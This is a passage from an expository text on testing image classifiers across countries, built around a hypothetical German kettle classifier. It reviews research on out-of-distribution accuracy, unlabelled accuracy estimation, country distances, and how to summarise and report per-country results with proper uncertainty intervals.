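The line can also slope downwards. Suppose that versions of the kettle classifier differ only in how often they use the tiles instead of the object's shape. A version that always uses shape is right 85% of the time in both countries. Tiles give the right answer 90% of the time in Germany and 30% in the country where the pattern reverses, so a version that uses them for half the pictures scores 87.5% in Germany and 57.5% abroad. For each point a version gains in Germany, it loses 11 abroad, so the validation score ranks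 the versions in the reverse order of their accuracy abroad.

If all the versions rely on the tiles equally and differ only in how well they recognise shapes, the line slopes upwards again. So the choice of models matters as well as the choice of countries. Teney, Lin and colleagues made a related point in a 2023 paper on inverse correlations in real datasets. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper as showing that a more diverse selection of models reveals patterns other than a strong positive correlation in a fraction of the datasets.

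On most benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training country are also more accurate abroad. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is a fault of the benchmarks, which contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. The pattern could also mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A test of whether models avoid misleading cues has to include places where those cues mislead. According to a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the cue's relation to the label must reverse or become much weaker in those places. Theory then predicts no strong positive correlation between accuracy in the training country and accuracy abroad. Most leading benchmarks do show such a correlation, so they are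 poor tests of methods for avoiding spurious correlations.

That seems right for comparing methods, but it doesn't mean a team should look for test countries where validation accuracy stops predicting test accuracy. If the classifier will be sold in thirty countries and tiles mislead it in two of them, those two should count as two out of thirty. A team that tested only on those two would learn which version doesn't rely on tiles, but it would badly underestimate how useful the validation score is elsewhere.

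### Subsets hidden inside a good correlation

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* looks for the downward line inside test sets whose overall line slopes upwards. Its method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, and measure each one's validation accuracy.
2. Record which test examples each model gets right.
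3. Search for a subset of the test examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with validation accuracy.
4. Measure that correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

In the largest example, models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect any abnormality were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test X-rays, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%). For wildlife pictures from a new camera location, the overall correlation was 0.89, but the search found a subset of 1,000 pictures (about 16%) with a correlation of −0.77. In the *PACS* collection, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of the 3,929 sketches.

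The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method wasn't simply collecting hard pictures. The results were weaker but in the same direction when the models used in the search had entirely different designs from those used in the check.

Better models tend to be less accurate on the subset containing 77% of the X-rays, but the loss can be tiny, because a correlation measures the direction and consistency of a trend, not its size. Suppose one model is 80% accurate on that subset and 50% accurate on the rest, while a better model is 78% and 70% accurate. The better model's overall accuracy is 76%, compared with 73% for the other. Adding X-rays that every model gets right also enlarges the subset while leaving the correlation almost unchanged, so a small number of X-rays that better models get wrong more often could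 account for the whole correlation.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. A better model will more often give the true answer to a mislabelled X-ray, which is then marked wrong. The check with the hardest examples doesn't rule this out, because nearly all models fail on those, which leaves little variation to correlate. But there is some evidence against wrong labels as the cause. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general models that match pictures with text, without training them on the task, the correlation on the chosen X-rays was 0.94. If most of these X-rays were mislabelled, better models of that kind should have done worse on them too.

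They also answer a more basic objection, that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps overall. They reply that a historical bias, such as the link between occupation and gender, can exist in both training and test data. A model that relies on it is then more accurate on average but still harms people who don't fit the pattern.

The German team can make a simpler check without thousands of models. It can plot each version's German score against its accuracy in each validation country and on groups the team named beforehand, such as outdoor kitchens. A dozen versions give only weak evidence, since a measured correlation of −0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.1. A clear downward trend would still be a good reason not to choose a version by its German score.

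### From one foreign test to another

Suppose the line for Kenya predicts that a version will score 70%, and the line for Vietnam predicts 74%. The version scores 73% in Kenya, 3 points better than predicted. If it also tends to beat its prediction in Vietnam, we can learn something from the Kenyan test about how well it works abroad in general. Otherwise, the Kenyan result adds nothing to what we could already predict about Vietnam from the German score.

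Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with language models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained models further on a few dozen examples from one dataset and scored them repeatedly during training, both on that dataset and on seven others. For each of the seven, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from the score on the training dataset, and kept the differences $e$ between the actual and predicted scores. For two test sets $d_1$ and $d_2$, the partial correlation is

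$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \operatorname{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}).$$

The correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. A single model's accuracy also varied widely between test sets. The largest model in one family, trained on the SNLI dataset, was 86.0% accurate on one other dataset and 49.7% accurate on another, where guessing would score 50%.

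The experiment's results may be too pessimistic for countries. Other researchers had built some of the test sets to fool models, each in a different way, whereas Kenya and Tanzania probably have many of the same stoves. The experiment also compared each model at different points in its training run, rather than comparing finished models. Still, it is a good reason to test in several countries that differ from one another. The German team can calculate the same correlations from its own results.

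### ImageNet progress and household photographs

For years ImageNet accuracy was the usual measure of progress in recognising objects. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) asked how much of that progress extended to objects in ordinary homes around the world. They tested 98 models on Dollar Street, which covers 54 countries, and on GeoDE. They also used the standard robustness tests, which contain sketches, artwork or objects in unusual positions. The table shows how many percentage points models gained on each test for every point gained on ImageNet.

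| Test | Points gained per ImageNet point | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| New ImageNet collection | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Sketches | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| Artwork and other renditions | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Unusual positions and backgrounds | 1.46 | 0.90 |

ImageNet accuracy ranked the models well on Dollar Street and predicted their scores there better than their scores on sketches. But over the whole range of models, accuracy rose by only 18.9 points on Dollar Street, compared with 33.5 on GeoDE and an average of 62.8 on the last three tests in the table. Anyone who judged progress by sketches would have greatly overestimated the improvement on images from real homes.

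The gap between regions also widened on Dollar Street, where accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones. The difference between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 points on GeoDE, where accuracy improved at similar rates in every region. Richards and colleagues suggest that curating more representative data would help more than scale alone. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer on such data cut the gap by more than two-thirds on both datasets.

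Some of the widening in the accuracy gap between regions could come from measuring it in percentage points. If a weak model scores 10% in one region and 6% in Africa, and a better one scores 50% and 39%, the gap grows from 4 points to 11 but stays about the same on the probit scale. The better model is still 11 points less accurate for African users, but its training method isn't necessarily more biased.

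The newest models in the comparison were from the generation of CLIP, FLAVA and DINOv2, so its exact figures are out of date, but the pattern has appeared again since then. In the 2026 check on Dollar Street described earlier, better models gained more on richer households. General-purpose models tested in 2025 were still much better at locating photographs from some regions than from others.

### Estimates from unlabelled photographs

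The German team may have thousands of Kenyan photographs and no labels for them. Several methods estimate accuracy from the photographs alone.

The simplest methods for estimating accuracy in a new country use the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its chosen label. One such method is Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). The classifier is right on 90% of the German validation photographs, so the team finds the confidence threshold that 90% of them exceed. If 74% of the Kenyan photographs exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy for Kenya is 74%. This fails if the classifier is confident in wrong labels. For example, a version that relies on tiles will have just as much confidence in a country where tiles lead to wrong labels.

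Another method uses *agreement*, the share of pictures on which two models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement often follows nearly the same line, and it can be measured without labels. Suppose one pair of versions agrees on 90% of the German photographs and 70% of the Kenyan ones, and another pair on 95% and 79%. Those two points give the slope of 0.8 and the intercept of −0.5 used above. A version that is 93% accurate in Germany should then be about 75% accurate in Kenya. The estimate will be too high if the versions make the same mistakes, for instance if they all call a gas ring a lamp.

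*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 test datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
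| *NICO++*, new settings | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife, new cameras (*WILDS*) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Wildlife, new locations (Terra Incognita) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19. Artificial corruption, which earlier studies had used most, was among the easiest cases. No method was effective on either of the wildlife collections, where the test pictures come from new places.

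Yu and colleagues blame spurious correlations for the failures on particular groups of people. In a set of portraits where most blond people are women, for example, models confidently classify blond men as not blond. When the researchers divided the *PACS* pictures by category, which creates groups without such a correlation, the methods worked well.

A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 15 points still ranks the models perfectly, so a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The correlations also compare different models on one dataset, whereas a team with a finished classifier wants to compare its accuracy across countries. The ten methods don't include the simplest one, which is to rank models by validation accuracy. ATC has a correlation of 0.99 on the new ImageNet collection, but validation accuracy already predicts accuracy there almost perfectly,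 so the unlabelled pictures may have added very little.

### Distances between countries

A distance between two countries' data could warn of trouble before anyone trains a model. *OT on the Map* calculates one with optimal transport, which extends the Wasserstein statistic from the section on spatial validation to whole pictures. For two collections of $n$ pictures each, it finds the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest average dissimilarity,

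$$D = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i,\,x'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

The dissimilarity $d$ can depend on the content of the two pictures, their locations, or both. For location, Zhang and colleagues tried geographic distance and GeoCLIP, a network that turns coordinates into a description of what places look like. GeoCLIP needs no pictures from the new country because it was pretrained on geotagged Flickr photographs.

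They compared these distances with the loss of accuracy relative to a local model, $\big(A(G \to K) - A(K \to K)\big)/A(K \to K)$. If a German model scores 70% in Kenya and a Kenyan one scores 82%, the loss is 15%. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between distance and loss, across pairs of countries:

| Data | Content | GeoCLIP | Content and GeoCLIP | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
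| Geo-YFCC pictures | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Geo-YFCC captions | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| GeoDE pictures | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Coordinates alone do strikingly well. The Geo-YFCC results may overstate how well GeoCLIP works, since those pictures come from Flickr, like the ones it was trained on, but it did well on satellite pictures too. Even the best combination leaves a lot unexplained, with an $R^2$ of 0.56 on Geo-YFCC and 0.15 on GeoDE, whose pictures of household objects are the closest to the German team's problem.

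Such a distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't predict the common case where models transfer better one way than the other. In the anaemia study, for example, models trained in Guatemala did well in countries whose own models did badly elsewhere.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, trained models of commuting in each of 48 American states and tested them on counties in the others. Their first measure of geographic shift is how much a neighbourhood's features, such as its population and shops, reveal about whether it belongs to the training state or the test county. The second is the change in Moran's I, a statistic for how alike neighbouring areas are. This measure has a direction, because its sign flips when the two places are swapped.

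For all four kinds of model, predictions were worse when the test county's features differed more from the training state's, and better when neighbouring areas were more alike in the test county than in the training state. All these associations were statistically significant, but with 2,265 counties and 48 training states even a tiny effect would be. For the most accurate model, a one-unit increase in the feature difference is associated with a drop of only about 0.006 in the overlap between predicted and real commuting, which averaged 0.60. The study compares parts of one country, so it can't show how well the measures work across borders.

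The distances are probably most useful for deciding where to collect data. When limited to 2,000 training examples, Zhang and colleagues chose the countries whose combined pictures were closest to those of China, Brazil or the United States. Models trained on these countries always beat those trained on randomly chosen ones. For Brazil, the countries chosen with GeoCLIP included Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

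### Why the team still needs some labels

All these estimates and distances use only the model, the German data and the Kenyan inputs, so none of them can detect concept shift. Suppose that 10% of the Kenyan photographs show drinking vessels that the classifier calls mugs, and that the team doesn't know whether Kenyans call them mugs or cups. Any such method gives the same estimate in both cases, but the classifier's real accuracy differs by 10 points, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 5 points in one of them.

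Zhou and colleagues measure only changes in the inputs, because nobody knows the real commuting flows in a new region. Most methods succeed on the *NICO++* collection, which is consistent with its large shift in inputs and small shift in labels.

The team can avoid this problem by drawing 200 Kenyan photographs at random and having local annotators label them. An accuracy of about 70% on that sample would have a standard error of 3.2 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. That is too imprecise to choose between two similar versions of the model, but precise enough to show that accuracy is far below a predicted 85%.

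## Summarising and reporting results over many countries

A test in several countries produces a score for each one, but readers usually want one or two numbers. Suppose the German team has tested its classifier in three countries. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the 8,000 photographs from the first country, 70% of the 1,000 from the second, and 50% of the 1,000 from the third.

Pooled accuracy, the share of all 10,000 photographs that the classifier labels correctly, is 84%. The three country scores average 70%, and the worst is 50%. All three figures are correct, so the team has to decide which one its readers need.

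### Which summary serves which decision

Pooled accuracy predicts the model's error rate in use if future photographs come from each country in the same proportions as the test photographs. They rarely do, because the number of test photographs from a country usually depends on how easy they were to collect. If the company expects 20% of its users in the first country, 50% in the second and 30% in the third, it should weight the countries' scores by those shares, which gives 68%.

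| Summary | Example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over photographs | 84% | Estimating total errors, if use has the same mix of countries as the test |
| Weighted by expected users | 68% | Estimating total errors for a known market |
| Equal weight per country | 70% | Judging how well the model does in a typical country |
| Worst country | 50% | Checking that every country on a fixed list meets a minimum |
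| Low percentile of countries | – | Setting a minimum for many countries while tolerating a few failures |

(Three countries are too few for a percentile.)

The choice of summary can change which of two models looks better. Suppose a second classifier scores 88%, 74% and 60% in the same countries. Its pooled accuracy is 83.8%, slightly below the first one's 84%, but its country average is 4 points higher and its worst score is 10 points higher. A team that picks its summary after seeing these figures can make either model look better.

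Weighting countries equally makes Luxembourg count as much as India, so it suits a claim about countries better than one about people. For wheat, Koh and colleagues give each photographic session equal weight so that the sessions with the most pictures don't dominate the average.

On some measures, a pooled score can be higher than the score for any group in the pool. In Koh and colleagues' wealth data, predictions for unseen countries correlated with the survey figures at 0.46 in rural areas and 0.59 in urban ones, but at 0.78 over both together. The pooled figure is higher because the model also gets credit for telling towns from villages. Pooling also hides much of the harm from the shift to new countries. Adding examples from the test countries to the training data raised the pooled correlation by only 0.05, but the rural one by 0.14. Pooling countries can inflate scores in the same way,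 so a team should calculate correlations and AUCs within each country before averaging them.

The drop in accuracy from the training country to other countries is a poor summary by itself. A model that is 55% accurate everywhere has no drop, but it is worse than one that is 90% accurate in the training country and 70% accurate elsewhere.

### The worst country and low percentiles

For a product sold in exactly twenty-four countries, the worst score among them is directly relevant. It is less useful as a description of how the model does in countries generally, because it tends to fall as the team tests more of them. If accuracy varies between countries along a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the expected worst score is:

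| Countries tested | Expected worst score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 56% |
| 9 | 52% |
| 24 | 47% |
| 100 | 40% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a study of five countries will usually report a better worst-country result than a study of a hundred, even if its model is no better.

The worst score is also noisy. Across random sets of nine countries, its standard deviation is about 7 points, compared with 4 points for the average. Small samples within countries also make the worst score lower. If the classifier were exactly 70% accurate in all twenty-four countries and the team had 100 photographs from each, chance alone would bring the lowest score down to about 61%.

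The percentile being estimated does not change with the number of countries tested. In the bell-curve example, the 10th percentile is about 55%, meaning that a tenth of countries have a lower accuracy. An estimate from twenty-four countries still depends on the few lowest scores, and an estimate from nine is almost the same as the lowest score.

Low percentiles work better when there are hundreds of groups. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict the star ratings of reviews, then tested it on 1,334 reviewers who were not in the training data. It was right for 71.9% of reviews on average, but accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, and the 10th percentile was 53.8%. Each reviewer had only about 75 reviews, so some of this spread was due to chance. They calculated that the 10th percentile would have been 65.4% if the model had been equally accurate for everybody, so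 most of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile must reflect real differences between reviewers. The same calculation is worth doing for countries before trying to explain why one scored badly.

### Countries as the sample

Suppose the German team can afford labels in only nine of its twenty-four test countries and chooses them at random. It collects 10,000 photographs in all. The country scores have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

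If $K$ is the number of countries, $\bar A$ their average score and $s$ the standard deviation, the usual 95% intervals are

$$\bar A \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}} \quad\text{for the average over all such countries,}$$

$$\bar A \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K}} \quad\text{for one further country.}$$

The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of countries and is 2.31 for nine. The first interval is 70% ± 9 points, so the average could plausibly lie between 61% and 79%. The second is 70% ± 29 points, so the next country could score between 41% and 99%.

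Treating the 10,000 photographs as independent draws would give an interval of 70% ± 0.9. That is about right for new photographs from the same nine countries in the same proportions, provided the photographs come from different homes. It is far too narrow for a claim about other countries, because photographs from one country have a lot in common. If the classifier does badly in Nigeria because of the local stoves, another thousand Nigerian photographs will confirm the problem there, but they won't show whether it exists in Peru. For estimating the average over countries, the 10,000 photographs give about as much information as 131 photographs that each come from a separately drawn country.

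The team could therefore narrow the ±9 interval by adding countries, since more photographs per country would barely change it. With 100 photographs from each of twenty-four countries, the interval would be about ±5, and the team would label only 2,400 photographs instead of 10,000.

Testing more countries gives a better estimate of how much accuracy varies between them, but it doesn't reduce that variation. So with a standard deviation of 12 points between countries, the interval for accuracy in one further country can never be much narrower than ±24 points.

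If the team cares only about the twenty-four countries on its list, it has already tested more than a third of them, and the interval for their average shrinks to about ±7.

### When the countries are not a random sample

Both formulas assume that the tested countries are a random sample of the countries the claim is about. This is the assumption most likely to fail. Teams usually test where data already exist, or where they have colleagues or customers. These places tend to be richer and better represented on the web, and several results in earlier sections suggest that models do better there. The average will then be too high, and the interval around it won't reflect this bias.

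Economists have the same difficulty with field experiments. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) cites energy-conservation trials in which the characteristics of the chosen sites were correlated with how well the programme worked. To allow for such selection, the paper proposes assuming a limit, $\Gamma$, on how much more or less likely any kind of dataset is in the target population than in the sample, then finding the worst error consistent with that limit. The result depends on $\Gamma$, which can't be estimated from the data, but varying $\Gamma$ shows how strong the selection would have to be to change a conclusion.

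Where possible, it is better to draw countries at random from a written list. The team can also divide the list by region or income first and draw some countries from each group, as long as it weights the results to match the full list.

The formulas also treat countries as independent, although Norway, Sweden and Denmark probably provide less information than three countries from different continents. And they assume that scores follow a bell curve, so with an average of 85% instead of 70%, the interval for one further country would extend to 114%. Calculating the interval on the probit or log-odds scale and then converting back keeps it below 100%.

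We can also estimate the chance of a new lowest score without assuming a bell curve. If the nine countries and the next one are all random draws, each of the ten is equally likely to be the worst, so the next country has a one-in-ten chance of scoring below the lowest score so far. With twenty-four tested countries, the chance is one in twenty-five. This is probably the most useful way to report a worst score, because it forecasts how likely the next country is to do worse and accounts for the number of countries tested.

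### Why a matrix of scores is a small sample

A full matrix of countries gives many scores, but they are not independent. All the scores in a row come from one trained model, and all those in a column come from one country's test data. The anaemia study's sixteen countries, for example, gave 240 scores for each kind of model, and a different Bolivian survey would have changed 30 of them at once.

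To see how much this matters, write the score of a model trained in country $i$ and tested in country $j$ as

$$A_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how good country $i$ is as a source of training data, $b_j$ is how easy country $j$ is to predict, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever is particular to the pair. Suppose these three parts vary independently, with standard deviations of 6, 10 and 4 points. A single score then has a standard deviation of 12.3 points. Treating 240 scores as independent would give the average a standard error of $12.3/\sqrt{240}$, or 0.8 points. The correct figure is

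$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{16}+\frac{10^2}{16}+\frac{4^2}{240}} \approx 2.9,$$

so the naive interval would be less than a third as wide as it should be. One remedy is to resample whole countries, removing or repeating a country's row and column together. Brima and colleagues' bootstrap resamples held-out children instead, so its intervals don't cover the choice of countries.

A one-to-many test is a single row of this matrix, so it is a sample of one for any claim about training countries. If Germany happens to be an unusually good source of training data, all twenty-four scores will be higher, and adding more test countries won't reveal this. In the example, the 6-point spread between training countries remains in the error of any general claim about one-country models, and a team with one row can't estimate its size. The team can therefore report only how well its German classifier does abroad,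 not how well classifiers trained in one country generally do.

Leave-one-country-out scores have a milder form of the same problem, since the models share most of their training data. Hornung and colleagues note that such overlap makes the variance of an average score notoriously hard to estimate, and that it is unclear which of the several existing methods work well in which situations.

### Intervals for transfer error

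Andrews and colleagues found a way to use the whole matrix without assuming that its entries are independent or follow a bell curve. Their data came from experiments in which people stated the sure sum they valued as much as a gamble. For example, someone might value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40. The data covered 44 groups of participants, or subject pools, from 14 papers, and 30 of the pools came from one study that compared countries.

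They compared two theories from economics with two machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number, which measures how strongly a person dislikes risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, which also allow for people overweighting small probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The machine-learning methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases each prediction mainly on similar gambles in the training data.

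When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested within a pool, both machine-learning methods had lower errors than expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 pools. The differences were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then built an interval for the error in a new pool:

1. Train the model on one pool and measure its error in each of the other 43.
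2. Repeat this with every pool as the training pool, which gives 1,892 errors.
3. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors as the limits of the interval.

The interval looks as though it should contain the next error 90% of the time, but the new pool would add a row and a column that nobody has seen. For $n$ pools, of which $r$ supply the training data, and an upper limit at quantile $\tau$, the guaranteed coverage is

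$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}-1.$$

With $n=44$, $r=1$ and $\tau=0.95$, this comes to 81%. The guarantee is for the worst case, in which all the unseen errors fall outside the limits, so the real coverage may be higher. It holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the pools are independent draws from one population of pools.

Some pools are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also divided each error by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted to the test pool itself. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model did as well as the best local fit. The 81% interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest was about as good as prospect theory in the best cases but much worse in the bad ones, a difference that average errors within a pool did not show.

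Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with the thirty samples from the cross-country study, whose participants had evaluated almost exactly the same gambles. The intervals for raw error were practically the same for all the methods. So the random forest did badly when the gambles changed, but it was no worse than the theories when mainly the people changed. It did worst after training on one of three pools in which the prizes never varied. A simple rule based on this predicted that the random forest's error would be 5.47 times prospect theory's for those three pools and 1.43 times for the rest. If the researchers had reported only the first analysis, readers might have concluded that flexible models transfer poorly between countries, when much of the difficulty came from the design of the experiments.

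Thirty pools from one study are also hardly independent draws, so Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis treating each of the 14 papers as one unit. The machine-learning methods again transferred worse. With 14 units, however, the same percentiles guarantee only 65% coverage.

The method's main limitation for tests by country is that it needs many countries to guarantee high coverage. Even the full range of errors from a ten-country matrix is guaranteed only 64% coverage, and guaranteeing 95% would take 79 countries. The bell-curve formula gives a 95% interval with nine countries because it relies on much stronger assumptions.

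The method also requires a full matrix. The German team has only one row, so the one-in-ten argument above suits it better.

### Multilevel and meta-analytic models

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a prediction model in several hospitals, some with thousands of patients and others with a few dozen. A common approach is random-effects meta-analysis, which separates real differences between places from luck within them. If $\hat A_k$ is the measured accuracy in country $k$ and $A_k$ the true accuracy, the model is

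$$\hat A_k = A_k + e_k, \qquad A_k \sim N(\mu,\tau^2), \qquad e_k \sim N(0,\sigma_k^2).$$

Here $\tau$ is the real spread between countries and no longer a quantile. $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of the score in country $k$, which the team can calculate from the number of photographs. Statistical software estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ and uses them to calculate an interval for a new country.

The model also gives a better estimate for each country than the raw score does, because it moves uncertain scores towards the average. It keeps a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma_k^2)$ of each country's deviation from the average. Suppose the average is 70%, $\tau$ is 12 points, and one country scored 40% on 50 photographs. The standard error of that score is 6.9 points, so the model keeps three-quarters of the 30-point deviation, and the estimate rises to about 48%. If the 40% had come from 1,000 photographs,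 the estimate would barely move. A worst-country figure based on these estimates is less likely to single out the country with the smallest sample.

A multilevel model does the same thing in one step, using the individual predictions instead of the country scores. It can include more levels, such as photographs within homes and homes within countries, and it can test whether accuracy depends on a factor such as national income. If it does, the interval for a new country of known income will be narrower. Nine countries, though, are unlikely to be enough to estimate more than one such relationship.

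These models still need enough countries to estimate the spread. With nine scores and a standard deviation of 12 points, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 23 points. The models also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution between countries. Andrews and colleagues compare their own intervals with those from Meager's analyses of microcredit experiments, which used a model of this general kind to produce intervals for new places. The intervals from Andrews and colleagues avoid the assumption about shape but need more data.

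### Comparing two models over the same countries

A number after a ± sign can mean several things, and papers don't always make it clear which. Koh and colleagues' wheat detector scored 49.6% on other continents, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. That standard deviation measures how much the score varied when they retrained the detector; it doesn't measure variation between countries. For their wealth model, the 0.06 after a correlation of 0.45 measures variation between five groups of test countries.

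Differences in difficulty between countries can make it look as though no method is better than another. Koh and colleagues warn that their wealth results may seem noisier than they are, because some groups of countries are harder than others for every method. Comparing the methods country by country avoids this problem. Suppose two classifiers average 70% and 73% over the same nine countries, each with a standard deviation of 12 points. Their separate intervals largely overlap. But if the second classifier's advantage in each country averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval for the average advantage is 3 ± 2.3 points. The second classifier is probably the better choice for a new country, although its accuracy there can't be predicted precisely.

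### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medicine has the most developed reporting rules. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. The checklist replaces one from 2015 and is meant to produce a complete account of why the researchers did the study, what they did and what they found.

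Collins and colleagues define evaluation data as data from participants who were not in the data used to train, tune or choose a model. They add that the data should represent the people for whom the model is meant. By this definition, the German team's validation photographs don't qualify. The data from the nine test countries meet the first condition, but they meet the second only if those countries represent the places where people will use the classifier.

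Collins and colleagues avoid the word "validation" for the final test of a model, because machine-learning researchers often use it to mean tuning and medical researchers use it to mean testing. A report that a model was "validated in nine countries" could therefore mean that its developers either tested or tuned it there. Collins and colleagues also write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Good results in nine countries support using the model in similar places, but how well it would work in other places remains unknown.

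Evaluation should cover how well a model ranks cases, but also calibration (whether the predicted probabilities are right), which AUC ignores, and whether using the model would improve decisions. TRIPOD-Cluster is a separate extension of the TRIPOD reporting guideline for data that come in groups, such as hospitals or countries.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist for any science that uses machine learning, based on a consensus of 19 researchers from fields including computer science, social science and biomedicine. The checklist is meant for planning a study as well as for reviewing and publishing one. Planning matters particularly for tests by country, because careful writing cannot make nine countries chosen for convenience into a random sample.

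The *WILDS* guidelines concern methods for handling distribution shift. Koh and colleagues ask developers to tune on the separate validation domains and use the test domains only for the final evaluation. They also ask for scores on both the training distribution and the new one. Without both, a reader can't tell whether a method is less affected by the shift or simply more accurate everywhere.

Many papers fall short of such standards. Collins and colleagues cite many systematic reviews which found that studies of prediction models often leave out key details, rarely follow open-science practices and tend to overstate their results. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a review of cancer studies, adds that incomplete reports prevent other researchers from testing a model independently. These findings concern clinical models and may not apply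 to image classifiers, where developers share code and data more often. Brima and colleagues say that the great majority of earlier studies predicting childhood anaemia reported scores without uncertainty intervals.

Following a checklist doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. Brima and colleagues state that they followed TRIPOD's AI guidelines, but the range of scores in their abstract is narrower than the one in their tables. A good reason to publish the score for every country is that readers can then catch such slips.

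### A model results table

The German team could publish the following table for the nine-country test. The figures are invented, and the ± values are 95% intervals for new photographs from the same country.

| Test data | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (validation set, also used for tuning) | 5,000 | 90 ± 1 |
| Austria | 2,400 | 86 ± 1 |
| Poland | 1,900 | 83 ± 2 |
| Japan | 2,000 | 79 ± 2 |
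| Mexico | 1,200 | 75 ± 2 |
| Kenya | 1,000 | 70 ± 3 |
| Vietnam | 700 | 68 ± 3 |
| Indonesia | 400 | 62 ± 5 |
| Nigeria | 300 | 55 ± 6 |
| Nepal | 100 | 52 ± 10 |
| **Average of the nine test countries** | 10,000 | 70 (95% interval 61 to 79) |
| **One further country** | – | 41 to 99 (95% interval) |
| Kenya, mixed-to-test control | 1,000 | 78 ± 3 |

Below the table, the team should say how it chose the nine countries and add its records of tuning and pretraining. It should also give the recall for each kind of object, at least in an appendix.

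At most, this table would justify a claim like: "Our classifier, fine-tuned on photographs from German homes, averaged 70% accuracy (95% interval 61% to 79%) in nine countries chosen at random from a list of twenty-four, compared with 90% in Germany. Its accuracy in another country on the list could be anywhere from about 41% to 99%." If the team had picked the nine countries for convenience, it would have to omit both intervals and report only the average and range of the nine scores.

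The table doesn't support several shorter sentences that would be more attractive in a press release. "The classifier is 78% accurate internationally" uses the pooled score, which is high because nearly two-thirds of the photographs come from Austria, Poland and Japan. "Accuracy never falls below 52%" treats the lowest of nine scores as a limit, but a tenth country would have a one-in-ten chance of scoring lower, and Nepal's 52% could itself be 10 points too high. "Training only on German homes lowers accuracy by 20 points" attributes the whole gap to the shift, but in Kenya, the only country with a control, the shift accounts for 8 of the 20 points. "The classifier works better in rich countries" fits the order of the rows, but the team would need more countries to separate the effect of income from the effects of distance, climate and the number of similar pictures in the pretraining data.
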